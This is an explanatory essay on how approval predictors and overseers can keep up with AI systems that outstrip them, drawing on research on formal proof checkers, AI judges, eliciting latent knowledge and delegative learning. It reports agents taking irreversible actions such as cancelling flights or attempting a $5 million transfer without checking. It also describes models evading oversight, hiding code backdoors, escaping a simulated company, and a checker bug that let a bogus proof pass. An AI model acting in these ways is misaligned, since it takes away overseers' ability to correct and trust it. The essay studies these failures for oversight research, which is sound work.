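In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A team of AI agents wrote it in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean code and required 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build Prove2Me, the platform the agents used. Prove2Me arranges mathematical statements in a tree and links them by proofs, so that agents can work on many branches at once. The tree resembles Christiano's, except that Lean checks every link, so a mistake in one branch can't spread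 unnoticed.

This leaves people with very little to judge. Anthropic reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a separate program confirmed that the theorem matches its statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. An overseer who accepts the axioms, the statement and the checker doesn't need to read the 13 million lines. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been formalizing a more modern proof of the theorem. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* quotes him as saying that such AI-written proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon".

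Proofs written by people can also be very hard to check by hand. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, is 15,000 pages long, according to Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem*. Software has now checked a work about half that long. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that the company Axiom Math used AI agents to turn the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra, geometry and number theory, into about 16 million lines of checked code. The company wasn't sure this would work, because the results in the project's roughly 7,654 pages build on one another and every connection had to stay intact.

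Mathematicians already accepted these results, but the Riemann hypothesis was unproven until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the help of the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, too many for any person to digest. A day after the announcement, the organization that develops Lean had run the checker and declared full confidence in the result. Overseers could therefore verify a proof that none of them could follow. For the correctness of formal proofs, the competence region grows as fast as a policy can write them.

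The checker still has to be right. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear to be checked. Lean's developers have since written a patch. The usual protection is to run several independent checkers. Lean's kernel, the small piece of code that verifies proofs, has been implemented in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in every implementation.

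It is harder to make sure that the checked statement is the one people care about. *Formalization of QFT?* discusses a project that used Lean to verify that a simple model satisfies the axioms of a quantum field theory. Physicists have no accepted definition of a quantum field theory, so the project had to choose one. Its choice excludes the theories that matter most in fundamental physics, so even a flawless proof can leave open whether it proves the right thing.

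In practical decisions, usually nobody can write down exactly what counts as correct, but there are exceptions. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Amazon's cloud storage service runs automatic solvers a billion times a day as part of its security controls. Engineers use formal verification to check chip designs, and researchers in France have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits, as Mehta reports. But a checker for the log files could prove at most that no program on the server opens the directory. Whether anybody will miss the files depends on what people want and what they will do later, and nobody has a formal definition of either.

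### AI judges

Where no formal checker exists, another AI system could judge the policy's actions. It can improve along with the policy and is inexpensive to query, so it might enlarge both the competence region and the query budget. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them. Deferral answers the second objection, because the policy waits for a verdict before acting. But people have to trust the judge, and the models they have most reason to trust may be weaker than the policy.

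Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how much weaker a judge can be. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

G and H are the two players' ratings. The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when its rating is 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues rated each model separately as Guard and as Houdini, then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

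They also calculated what happens under *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance of success when the final model is 400 points above the original overseer in general ability and the number of steps is optimal.

| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Who gains more from general ability | Nested success at a 400-point gap |
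|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Stay hidden among five villagers | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of its assigned answer | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malfunction in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a simulated AI company | Guard | 9.4% |

The slopes of these ratings are another measure of the growth rates in the race. In three of the four games, more capable models improved more at guarding than at evading. The exception, Backdoor Code, is less worrying than it looks, because better models succeeded more often by writing more backdoors that worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot. Judges as capable as the policy might therefore keep up with it.

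A weaker judge does much worse, and nesting doesn't fix this because every step has to succeed. Five steps with a 90% chance each have only a 59% chance of all succeeding. The best of the four rates, 51.7% in Debate, is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random. All four fall further as the gap widens.

The percentages themselves are weak evidence about real systems, because Engels and colleagues extrapolated them from fitted lines and used prompts to make the models deceptive. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and pretending to escape from a company is very different from doing it. A judge that could pass hard cases to a person might do better than one that always has to decide.

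These games have a winner, but overseers often have to judge a plan before anyone can know how it will turn out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on this kind of judgement by asking which of two AI safety research proposals was better. To get labels, they had experienced researchers score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. They kept only judgements in which the researchers had strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

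This left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score was uncertain by about ten percentage points, and almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals responded to different research questions, choosing correctly 69% of the time. That leaves only about four correct choices among the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals responded to the same question. On such pairs, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. They think future models could close the gap with humans.

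The test may underestimate both people and models. One reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 wrote out little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

The human scores are also a problem for the approval predictor. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Discussion and the filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%, and the two-point minimum raised it further. A predictor can't reliably predict verdicts on which the overseers barely agree, so the competence region is small for questions like these. Discussion can enlarge it, but takes the overseers' time. The filters don't enlarge it, because they only remove doubtful cases from a test, and a policy's proposals can still include such cases.

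### Overseers who learn from the policy

If the policy knows something its overseers don't, they might learn it from the policy. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The AI system AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Schut and colleagues developed a method for extracting new concepts from AlphaZero and finding positions that illustrate each one. Four top grandmasters studied such positions, and all four got better at solving them.

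This is encouraging because each concept applies to many positions. An overseer who learns one can judge a class of actions they could not understand before, just as one equation extended the competence region in the network example. The experiment also suggests that some of what is in a superhuman system looks incomprehensible only because it is unfamiliar.

But the four grandmasters are among the best human players, and they learned from a system that had no incentive to mislead them. Chess also has an independent test of whether a lesson is sound, because players who rely on a bad concept lose games. The overseer of Christiano's particle accelerator would have no such test before building it. If the policy teaches the overseer why its design is good, the overseer will approve more of its designs, and the predictor will defer less. That is progress only if the lessons are true, because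 false lessons would only teach the overseer to agree with the policy.

Speed is also a difficulty, because each grandmaster has to learn every concept personally, while a policy can pass whatever it learns to all its copies at once. Grandmasters can keep up only if a few concepts account for most of what is new in the policy's actions.

### Using confident answers as new data

A more ambitious idea is to have the predictor extend the competence region itself. It learns from the cases people can judge, answers some slightly harder ones with confidence, and adds these answers to its training data. It can then answer even harder cases without further help from the overseer.

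Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) show in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how even one such step can fail. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and might involve swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. The AI's prediction model must account for any tampering to predict the picture correctly, so in a sense it contains information about the tampering. Its developers therefore train a "reporter" to answer questions about what is really happening, using only cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers.

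At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training. A *direct translator* puts the information in the prediction model into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. They give the same answers until a plan fools people, and then only the direct translator reports the tampering. Developers can't tell from the training data which one they have. An ordinary approval predictor is a human simulator by design, since it predicts what the overseer would say. If it supplies its own training data, it may extend the overseer's blind spots along with their competence.

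Suppose somebody found a method that avoided this failure. Several alignment researchers, responding to Christiano and colleagues, argued that it would have to be surprisingly powerful. They considered a method with two guarantees:

- It never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
- It correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside those its training data came from.

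Every new "yes" is correct, so the developers can safely add it to the training data. They then train another reporter on the larger set and repeat the process. Each round is guaranteed to add at least one more case while any remain, so a method that extends human judgement by a single case seems able to extend it to all of them. This also assumes that the developers can always find a prediction model whose internals contain what the next step needs.

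The researchers doubted that any method could go so far, because the right way to extend a concept often depends on what people value. A plan might turn the diamond into its mirror image, atom by atom. It would still be a diamond in a vault, and nobody would mind. If surgery did the same to a pet dog, the dog would seem healthy but would starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A reporter that extends both "the diamond is safe" and "the dog is healthy" correctly has to know that mirroring matters for the dog but not for the diamond. The researchers asked where it could have learned this if its training data contained only simple factual questions. They regarded the argument as a step towards an impossibility proof, but they had not found one.

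One reply was that a system could keep extending its competence forever without learning to handle harder cases. A system that can classify essays up to a certain length could learn to ignore one blank space at the end, then two, then three, adding new cases each time. The researchers agreed that a better guarantee might have to cover a share of the remaining cases instead of just one.

Other readers thought the reporter could leave ambiguous cases open and the AI could choose plans whose outcome is clear. That would be safe, but it doesn't solve the original problem, because an approval predictor that leaves a case open defers it, and a policy that avoids such cases gives up some of its advantage. The researchers also suspected that a reporter would need to understand human values just to recognize which cases to leave open.

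Another objection was that small error rates add up. Suppose each new answer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong, and the method has to extend to about half a million settings of 20 switches. The chance that it gets them all right is about 10⁻²²³. With a 1% risk at each step, the chance of no mistakes falls below one half after 69 steps.

Several readers' most basic objection was that the process can't produce information that wasn't in the original data and assumptions. The researchers answered that nobody knows how much those data imply, and that the repeated steps might be a slow way of working it out. They accepted a suggestion to remove the paradox by trusting each answer less the further it lies from the original examples. But confidence would then eventually fall so low that the predictor would have to ask its overseers.

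For a KWIK learner, the repetition achieves nothing. The learner predicts an answer only when all its surviving hypotheses agree, so adding that answer to its data eliminates none of them. Its competence region grows only when the overseer answers a question that the learner couldn't. The learner's answers can still help the overseer do this. In the prime-counting example, someone who trusts the two smaller counts can supply the larger one.

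### Does judgement improve along with planning?

In a discussion in December 2022, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, disagreed about whether such help will be good enough, among other points. Christiano's plan was to train a planning AI by having people evaluate a random sample of its decisions with help from supervisor AIs.

Alfour described how this might go wrong. The supervisors and humans can evaluate plans up to one day ahead, and the planner learns to avoid bad plans of that length. Later, the planner becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a plan that is harmful in the long run. The evaluators approve it because they can't evaluate plans that far ahead.

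In Christiano's design, the planner and the supervisor are two parts of the same model and see the same data. Training rewards the planner for good plans and the supervisor for accurate answers. Christiano asked how the planner could have learned to plan years ahead without having carried out any such plans. Perhaps it reasons deductively, or applies what works over a few steps to many more. He then asked why the same mechanism, whatever it is, wouldn't also help the supervisor.

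Alfour suggested that a planner trained on increasingly complicated real-world tasks might learn general problem-solving methods and then use them to invent new ones, with unpredictable results. Christiano replied that this didn't explain why the supervisor would miss out on these methods. Alfour also worried that an AI, its tools and its surroundings could together form a larger system that nobody had aligned. Christiano thought this only moved the problem elsewhere, because the supervisor is also supposed to evaluate a plan's effects on later systems.

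They didn't agree. Christiano seems right that nobody can simply assume the planner will generalize and the supervisor won't. If the same training improves both, the policy's range and the competence region may grow at similar rates. But Christiano's own research concerned a way the supervisor could still fall behind, in which the planner may use information that the supervisor doesn't draw on when it answers questions, just as a human simulator ignores the prediction model's information about the camera.

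TASTE gives some reason to think that a model's ability to judge can lag behind its ability to carry out tasks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on it, although both were among the best models at carrying out tasks as agents. But both are general-purpose models, whereas Christiano's supervisor would be trained specifically to judge.

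## The case for asking only where an error would matter

A coding agent often takes actions that nobody has ruled on but that couldn't do much damage, such as naming a temporary file in a new way. A KWIK learner or the agent of Plaut and colleagues may ask about such an action anyway, because neither one's rule for asking depends on the stakes. Some researchers therefore drop premise 3, that an honest predictor must abstain wherever the verdict is open. They would have the predictor guess when an error would do little damage and ask only when it would do a lot.

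### The cost rule

Chow set out the basic rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which concerns pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, such a system should abstain when its expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. For an approval predictor, let p be the probability that the overseer would refuse an action, H the harm if it goes ahead anyway, and c the cost of asking. The predictor should ask, instead of approving the action itself, when

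p × H > c.

If asking is as bad as 10 units of harm, the predictor should ask about a possible harm of 1,000 when its probability is above 1%, and about a harm of 1,000,000 when its probability is above 0.001%. It should never ask about a harm of less than 10, however unfamiliar the action. As the possible harm grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero, and in the limit the predictor asks whenever it has any doubt, as a KWIK learner does.

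The predictor can also refuse an action without asking. If the action would have been acceptable, refusing it loses its benefit, B. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if p × H and (1 − p) × B are both greater than c. The table applies this rule with c set to 10 units.

| Benefit if acceptable (B) | Harm if not (H) | Ask when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | never |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1% and 50% |
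| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001% and 99% |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | never |

In the last row, the predictor rejects the action unless it predicts with near certainty that the action is safe, because asking would lose 10 units and the action would gain only 5.

In the earlier example, an improved coding agent took 3,000 unfamiliar actions a day, and the overseer had time for 200 questions. Suppose the overseer would refuse 2% of those actions, the predictor can't tell which, and all of them would be valuable if acceptable. If 150 of the actions could each do 1,000 units of harm and the rest at most 100 each, the expected harm is 20 units for each of the 150 and at most 2 for each of the others. The predictor asks about the 150 and approves the other 2,850. About 57 of those approvals are wrong, and together they do up to 5,700 units of harm. Asking about all 2,850 would have meant a loss of 28,500 units,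 or 10 per question.

An overseer with a fixed query budget can apply the rule by answering the questions with the highest expected loss and leaving the rest to the predictor. This is equivalent to raising c until the questions fit the budget. Errors still occur, but mostly where they do the least harm.

### Asking only if the answer could change the decision

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied a more general version of the rule to language models. The model estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its decision on average, and asks the question if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. When the answer would settle the matter completely, the improvement equals the smaller of p × H and (1 − p) × B, so the method agrees with the rule for approving actions.

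Dong and colleagues had models ask yes-or-no questions to identify an animal, which was worth 1 point, or to diagnose a patient, which was worth 10. They compared their method with one that stops asking once the model is 90% confident. In one pair of examples, each question lost the model 0.05 points. By the eighth question about the animal, the value of asking had fallen to 0.05 points, and the model's guess, an alpaca, was correct. The confidence rule would have continued to the seventeenth question and given the same answer. For the patient, it would have stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome. The new method asked four more and changed the diagnosis to constipation.

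Raising the penalty for each question from 0.01 to 0.05 points cut the average number of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash asked about animals from 8.5 to 4.2, but the number it asked about patients fell only from 7.6 to 7.0. The rule should produce this difference, although GPT-4.1 barely reduced its questions on either task. The method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and penalty. It did badly when the penalty was very high, and at 0.20 points per question, a model that never asked anything did better.

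### Two eggs and a million floors

Under the cost rule, the predictor will sometimes be wrong. With a million hypotheses, allowing a single mistake cut the worst case from 999,999 questions to 2,000. Sayedi and colleagues use a slightly better rule to reduce this to about √(2|H|), or roughly 1,414 questions, where |H| now stands for the number of hypotheses.

The idea comes from a well-known puzzle. You have two identical eggs, both of which you may break, and want to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, you would have to try every floor in order from the bottom, because once it breaks you can't test anything else. With two, you can use the first to skip floors and, if it breaks, test the skipped floors one at a time with the second.

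In a building of 999,999 floors, skipping 1,000 at a time takes up to about 2,000 drops. Fewer are needed if each jump is one floor shorter than the last. The first drop is from floor 1,414, the next is 1,413 floors higher, the next 1,412, and so on. Each extra drop of the first egg leaves one floor fewer for the second egg to test, so the total never exceeds 1,414. The jumps cover the whole building because 1,414 + 1,413 + … + 1 = 1,000,405.

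The learner's one permitted mistake corresponds to breaking the first egg. Under the simpler rule, the learner asks whenever at least 1,000 hypotheses disagree with the majority. Under the smarter rule, this threshold starts at 1,414 and falls by one with each question. By exact count, the smarter rule needs at most 1,412 questions for a million hypotheses, so the square-root estimate is slightly too high. A learner allowed 20 mistakes never has to ask. It can always follow the majority, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses.

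### When every mistake is a refusal

These savings depend on someone telling the learner about its mistakes, and nobody corrects an approval predictor when it wrongly approves something. But another algorithm by Sayedi and colleagues can be applied so that its only mistakes are unnecessary refusals.

Consider the overseer's checklist again, drawn from 40 possible conditions, which may take a KWIK learner more than a million questions to learn. The predictor can instead sort the conditions into those it knows are on the list, those it knows are not, and those still undecided. It then treats each proposed action as follows:

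1. If the action fails a condition known to be on the list, the predictor refuses it.
2. If the action fails no conditions, or only conditions known to be off the list, the predictor approves it.
3. Otherwise, the action fails at least one undecided condition. If it fails exactly one, the predictor asks the overseer.
4. If it fails two or more, the predictor refuses it without asking.

Each question settles one condition, so 40 questions are always enough. The predictor can be wrong only in step 4, by refusing something the overseer would have approved. If somebody corrects it, it learns that at least two conditions are not on the list, which saves at least two questions. If nobody does, it may repeat the mistake, but it never approves anything the overseer would refuse.

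This works only for overseers with this kind of rule, and it can hold back a policy with new ideas. If every new plan fails several undecided conditions, the predictor refuses them all without learning which were acceptable. Deferral is then rare for the same reason it is rare with an overseer who rejects every particle accelerator they don't understand.

### Choosing which ambiguity to resolve

A predictor that can ask only a few questions also has to choose the right ones. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines training a system to recognize good outcomes from examples of happy and suffering people. The examples might not show whether a happy-looking, human-shaped machine also counts, or whether wind or altitude matters. The system could spend its first two weeks asking about wind and altitude, and ask whether brains are necessary only after its programmers had lost interest.

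Even questions about borderline examples can be useless. In the parable of the tanks, a network that has learned to measure brightness instead of recognizing Soviet tanks might show people meaningless grey images of intermediate brightness to find the exact boundary of its concept. They would say that none of these was a Soviet tank, and the network would only learn its mistaken rule more precisely. Taylor and colleagues suggest that an active learner, which chooses its own questions, could instead pick out a picture of an American tank on a sunny day.

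*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers the general criterion of asking only about what distinguishes the plans that might be best. In its example, a robot can take four steps through a grid containing different foods, and only two routes might be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

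Asking only where an error would matter would avoid many of the questions about wind, but perhaps not all of them. If the system took seriously the idea that people's lives are worth more at high altitude, its best plan might involve moving everyone up a mountain, and it would have to ask about elevation. To avoid asking, it needs to know in advance that such ideas are unlikely. Soares suggests that a system with a good model of people may already have the data to work this out, and that the difficulty is getting the system to use the data correctly. A model trained on large amounts of human writing should know that people care more about brains than about wind. But if the predictor uses its model of the overseer to choose what to ask, a gap in that model may also keep it from asking the question that would reveal the gap.

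Better-chosen questions help in practice. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot identify which aspects of a task its teacher had conveyed poorly and focus its questions on those. In simulation, when the robot could ask only a few questions, this approach did up to 30.8% better than a standard method. In a user study, telling people what to pay attention to when answering improved the results further.

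Sometimes the agent can find the answer without the overseer. *When Should AI Agents Ask* (2026) studies agents that need to know the requirements for a purchase. They can search through documents, get on with other work or ask a person, who in some settings is available only a quarter of the time. Asking may then mean waiting, but an agent loses less time if it can do something useful in the meantime.

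### Estimating the harm of something new

The predictor must estimate both numbers in the cost rule, the probability of harm (p) and its size (H). *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which is impossible in practice. An error in H matters just as much. Suppose the predictor estimates p at 0.5% and H at 1,000 units. The expected harm is 5 units, which is below the threshold for asking, so it approves the action. If the harm would really be a million units, the expected harm is 5,000, or 500 times that threshold.

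Such errors are most likely with unfamiliar actions. The coding agent might judge that deleting old, backed-up logs could do little harm because it doesn't know that another team reads them. That missing fact affects both how likely the overseer is to refuse and how much harm the deletion would do. The predictor could instead assume the worst plausible harm, like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, but then it would have to ask about almost everything unfamiliar. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the models' probabilities were also less reliable for medical diagnoses, where errors are more serious, than for animals, which is some cause for concern.

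Language-model agents also don't seem to become more careful on their own when an action has consequences. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task, while the other differs in a single detail that gives it a reason to refuse or ask for clarification. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

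About half the pairs involved changing something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, and the others only required a report. On average, models stopped when they should have in 58.5% of the first kind and 61.8% of the second. If the models had weighed the consequences, they should have done better on the first kind. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Three tried to transfer $5 million, and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

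Better agents won't necessarily fix this. A model that completed one task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop correctly on the other. But these agents weren't applying an explicit rule for weighing consequences, and a separate predictor designed to estimate harm might do better.

### Harms that don't average out

Even with perfect estimates, the cost rule can allow a disaster. Suppose a policy takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a probability just under 0.001% of doing a million units of harm. Under the rule, none of these actions warrants a question that costs 10 units. But the chance of at least one disaster is about 10% each day and about 50% over a week.

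This is acceptable in terms of expected cost, because asking about every action would cost 100,000 units a day, slightly more than the expected harm. A company that can absorb an occasional large loss might reasonably accept that risk. But if there would be no recovery from the first disaster, losses can't average out over time, and the learner can't learn from its mistake.

The rule also applies to each action separately, so a policy could carry out a dangerous plan in a thousand steps, each with too little expected harm to justify a question. To prevent this, the predictor would have to estimate the harm of whole plans, which is harder.

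Even if the predictor does all this well, the number of questions depends on how many unfamiliar actions carry high stakes. At present, the stakes vary widely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes agents used for tasks ranging from email triage to cyber espionage. In the example with 3,000 unfamiliar actions a day, only 5% could do serious harm, so the overseer would receive 150 questions a day, within the budget of 200. If half of them could, the overseer would receive 1,500.

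A more powerful policy probably has more actions where an error would matter, because the abilities that make it useful also let it do more damage. If the possible harm of an action grows tenfold, the predictor's estimate of the chance of that harm must be ten times lower for the policy to act without asking. The predictor can become more accurate about familiar kinds of action by learning from past answers, but it has no past answers for new kinds. A policy that mostly takes unfamiliar, high-stakes actions would therefore bring the deferral rate back to nearly 100%.

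### Trying things reversibly first

One reply is that the stakes depend on how the policy carries out an action. Instead of deleting the log directory, the coding agent could move it somewhere else for a month and move it back if anyone complains. If this reduces the possible harm from 1,000 units to 15, a 2% risk means an expected harm of 0.3 units instead of 20, which is far too little to justify losing 10 units by asking. The overseer may also learn from the trial that another team reads the logs.

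Xie, Tajwar and colleagues tested a related idea with simulated robots in *When to Ask for Help* (2022). Their agent acts freely while it learns, and asks for help when it predicts that it can't recover from its current state, for example after pushing an object off a table. A person then resets the environment. On object-handling tasks, the agent needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

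The person also has to tell the agent which of its earlier states were irreversible, but this takes few answers. Every state after an irreversible one is irreversible too, so the agent can find the point where it got stuck by asking about the middle of the sequence, then the middle of the half that contains that point, and so on. For a sequence of 10,000 steps, about 14 answers are enough.

But the agent has to learn which states are irreversible, and Xie and colleagues accept that it will inevitably enter some of them while exploring. This is acceptable in their experiment because "irreversible" means only that the robot can't recover by itself, and a person can still put the object back on the table. The same approach doesn't work for harm that nobody can repair, such as wiping a company's only backups, because the agent would have to cause the harm before it could recognize it.

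Some actions, such as sending an email or revealing a secret, can't be made reversible, though an agent can often check more before it takes them. In the flight example, the agent could have looked for a suitable replacement before cancelling. But these checks help only if the agent acts on what it finds. In Liu and colleagues' tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen that reason.

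Trials can also miss harms that are slow to appear. If the other team reads its logs only once a quarter, a month may pass without a complaint, and the agent will delete the logs. A trial of a more complicated plan may produce results that somebody has to interpret. If that person is the overseer, the trial only postpones the question, and it may not provide an answer at all if the overseer can't tell a good result from a bad one.

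## Whether falling query rates carry over to a policy better than its overseer

When a trial produces results that the overseer can't interpret, the policy has in some respect surpassed its overseer. The theorems that show questions becoming rare don't obviously apply to such a policy. Cohen and Hutter, and Plaut and colleagues, measure an agent against its mentor and prove that it ends up doing about as well as the mentor, or possibly better in Cohen and Hutter's case, while asking less and less. The argument for rising deferral rates concerns a policy that beats its overseer by doing things the overseer would not have thought of. People can therefore accept all these proofs and still disagree about whether deferral will remain practical.

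### What makes an agent ask

The designs differ in what prompts a question, and greater capability affects each prompt differently.

| What prompts a question | Design | Effect of greater capability |
|---|---|---|
| The mentor might do better | Pessimistic agent | Fewer questions, because the agent has less to gain from the mentor |
| Models of the mentor disagree | Cautious imitator, KWIK learner | More questions if the agent explores, because models that have always agreed may differ in new situations |
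| The situation is unlike earlier ones | Agent with a distance test | More questions if the agent explores, because it has no similar case on record |

In the earlier example of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the mentor might earn 0.9 and the agent's own plan was worth 0.5, so the agent deferred 20% of the time. If the agent finds a plan worth 0.8, it defers 5% of the time, and if it finds one worth 0.9, it doesn't defer at all.

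A pupil can reasonably stop asking a teacher once it no longer expects the teacher to do better, but that is a poor reason for an overseer to stop checking a policy. A policy that far surpassed its overseer would never expect the overseer to do better, so it would never ask, even about its strangest plans. An approval predictor has to predict whether the overseer would approve of a plan, and the overseer might reject a plan even if it is better than their own.

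The other two prompts for a query are closer to what an approval predictor needs, but exploration triggers them. Suppose one model of the overseer predicts approval for deleting any log older than 30 days, and another predicts approval only inside the agent's own workspace. While the agent deletes old logs in its workspace, the two predictions match and it doesn't need to ask. They differ once it proposes deleting old logs on a shared server. A more capable agent that finds more places to clean up will encounter more of these differences. So a proof that the pessimistic agent asks less as it improves is not evidence that an agent that uses an approval predictor will too.

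### Asking less by keeping to precedent

The pessimistic agent can safely stop asking because it avoids doing anything new. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that its mentor would never take, provided its world-models can compute which actions those are. Suppose the mentor would never edit a production database by hand. The agent won't either, so nobody has to decide whether a particular edit would be acceptable. The deferral rate may then fall close to zero without anyone finding out how an approval predictor would handle such an edit.

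A low deferral rate can thus mean that the predictor has learned to judge new kinds of action, or that the policy doesn't propose any. Telling these apart requires counting the actions that are new in kind as well as the questions. Ten questions in 10,000 actions would be impressive if 3,000 of the actions were new in kind and the predictions about them were right, but if none were new, it would only show that the predictor can handle routine work.

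An agent that keeps to precedent can still outperform its mentor. Suppose a mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2, so the mentor averages 0.75. Cohen and Hutter, who give this example, prove that in the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. It therefore earns more than the mentor by taking one of the mentor's own actions more often.

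For realistic tasks, Cohen and Hutter offer only an informal argument. People often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what they have observed, and a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect such an agent to do modestly better than a human mentor. They know of only one stronger performance guarantee for environments this general, and an agent that satisfies it can't behave safely.

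### An agent that outgrows its advisor

Kosoy (2019) proved in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can approach the best possible performance while asking its overseer a limited number of questions, even if the overseer performs far worse.

At each step, Kosoy's agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, an advisor acts and the agent watches. The agent also sees the reward for each state it reaches. Each of its hypotheses combines a model of the world with a model of the advisor, and one of these combinations is true. The world may contain traps, which permanently reduce the reward that the agent can hope for. The advisor must satisfy two conditions in every state:

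- The advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap.
- The advisor takes an optimal action with a probability greater than some number ε, which may be small.

Kosoy calls such an advisor "sane". This is a much weaker requirement than in a previous version of the theory, where the advisor had to be more likely to choose the optimal action than any other action, according to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*.

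The agent draws a hypothesis at random, according to the current weights, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. It drops any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If one does, the agent delegates to the advisor. A sane advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe. An action that passes the check is therefore safe unless the agent has dropped the true hypothesis.

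Suppose a disk is full, and the coding agent can either compress old logs or move them to cheaper storage. Under hypothesis A, moving them is best, but the advisor does so 10% of the time and compresses them otherwise. Under hypothesis B, moving them risks losing data, and the advisor always compresses them. The agent starts by giving the two hypotheses equal weight and drops a hypothesis when its weight falls below 1%.

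When the agent follows A and wants to move the logs, it has to delegate, because B implies that the advisor would never move them. If the advisor moves them even once, B is false, and the agent can move them every time from then on. If the advisor only compresses them, the agent drops A after 44 delegations. So if A is true, the agent will most likely end up always moving the logs, although its advisor moves them only one time in ten.

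The questions become more numerous as the best action becomes more foreign to the advisor. If the advisor under hypothesis A moved the logs only once in a thousand times, the agent might have to delegate about 4,600 times before it could drop A. In general, apart from a small chance of failure, the number of delegations over the agent's whole life is at most of the order of

ln N / (η × ε),

where N is the number of hypotheses and ε is small. The reason is that the agent starts with an uncertainty of ln N, and each delegation removes, on average, an amount at least proportional to η × ε.

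An agent that plans further ahead needs a lower threshold, but Kosoy's bound on delegations grows only with the fourth root of the planning horizon. A horizon 10,000 times as long makes the bound ten times as high. The bound grows much faster with the number of hypotheses. Leaving out logarithmic factors, going from a hundred hypotheses to a million multiplies the bound by a million.

### How foreign the best action may be

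Kosoy's theorem is the clearest formal evidence that an agent can surpass its overseer without asking ever more often. But it requires the advisor to have some chance of taking the best action. If the overseer of the particle accelerator would never take one of the steps the best design needs, ε is zero at that step and the theorem doesn't apply.

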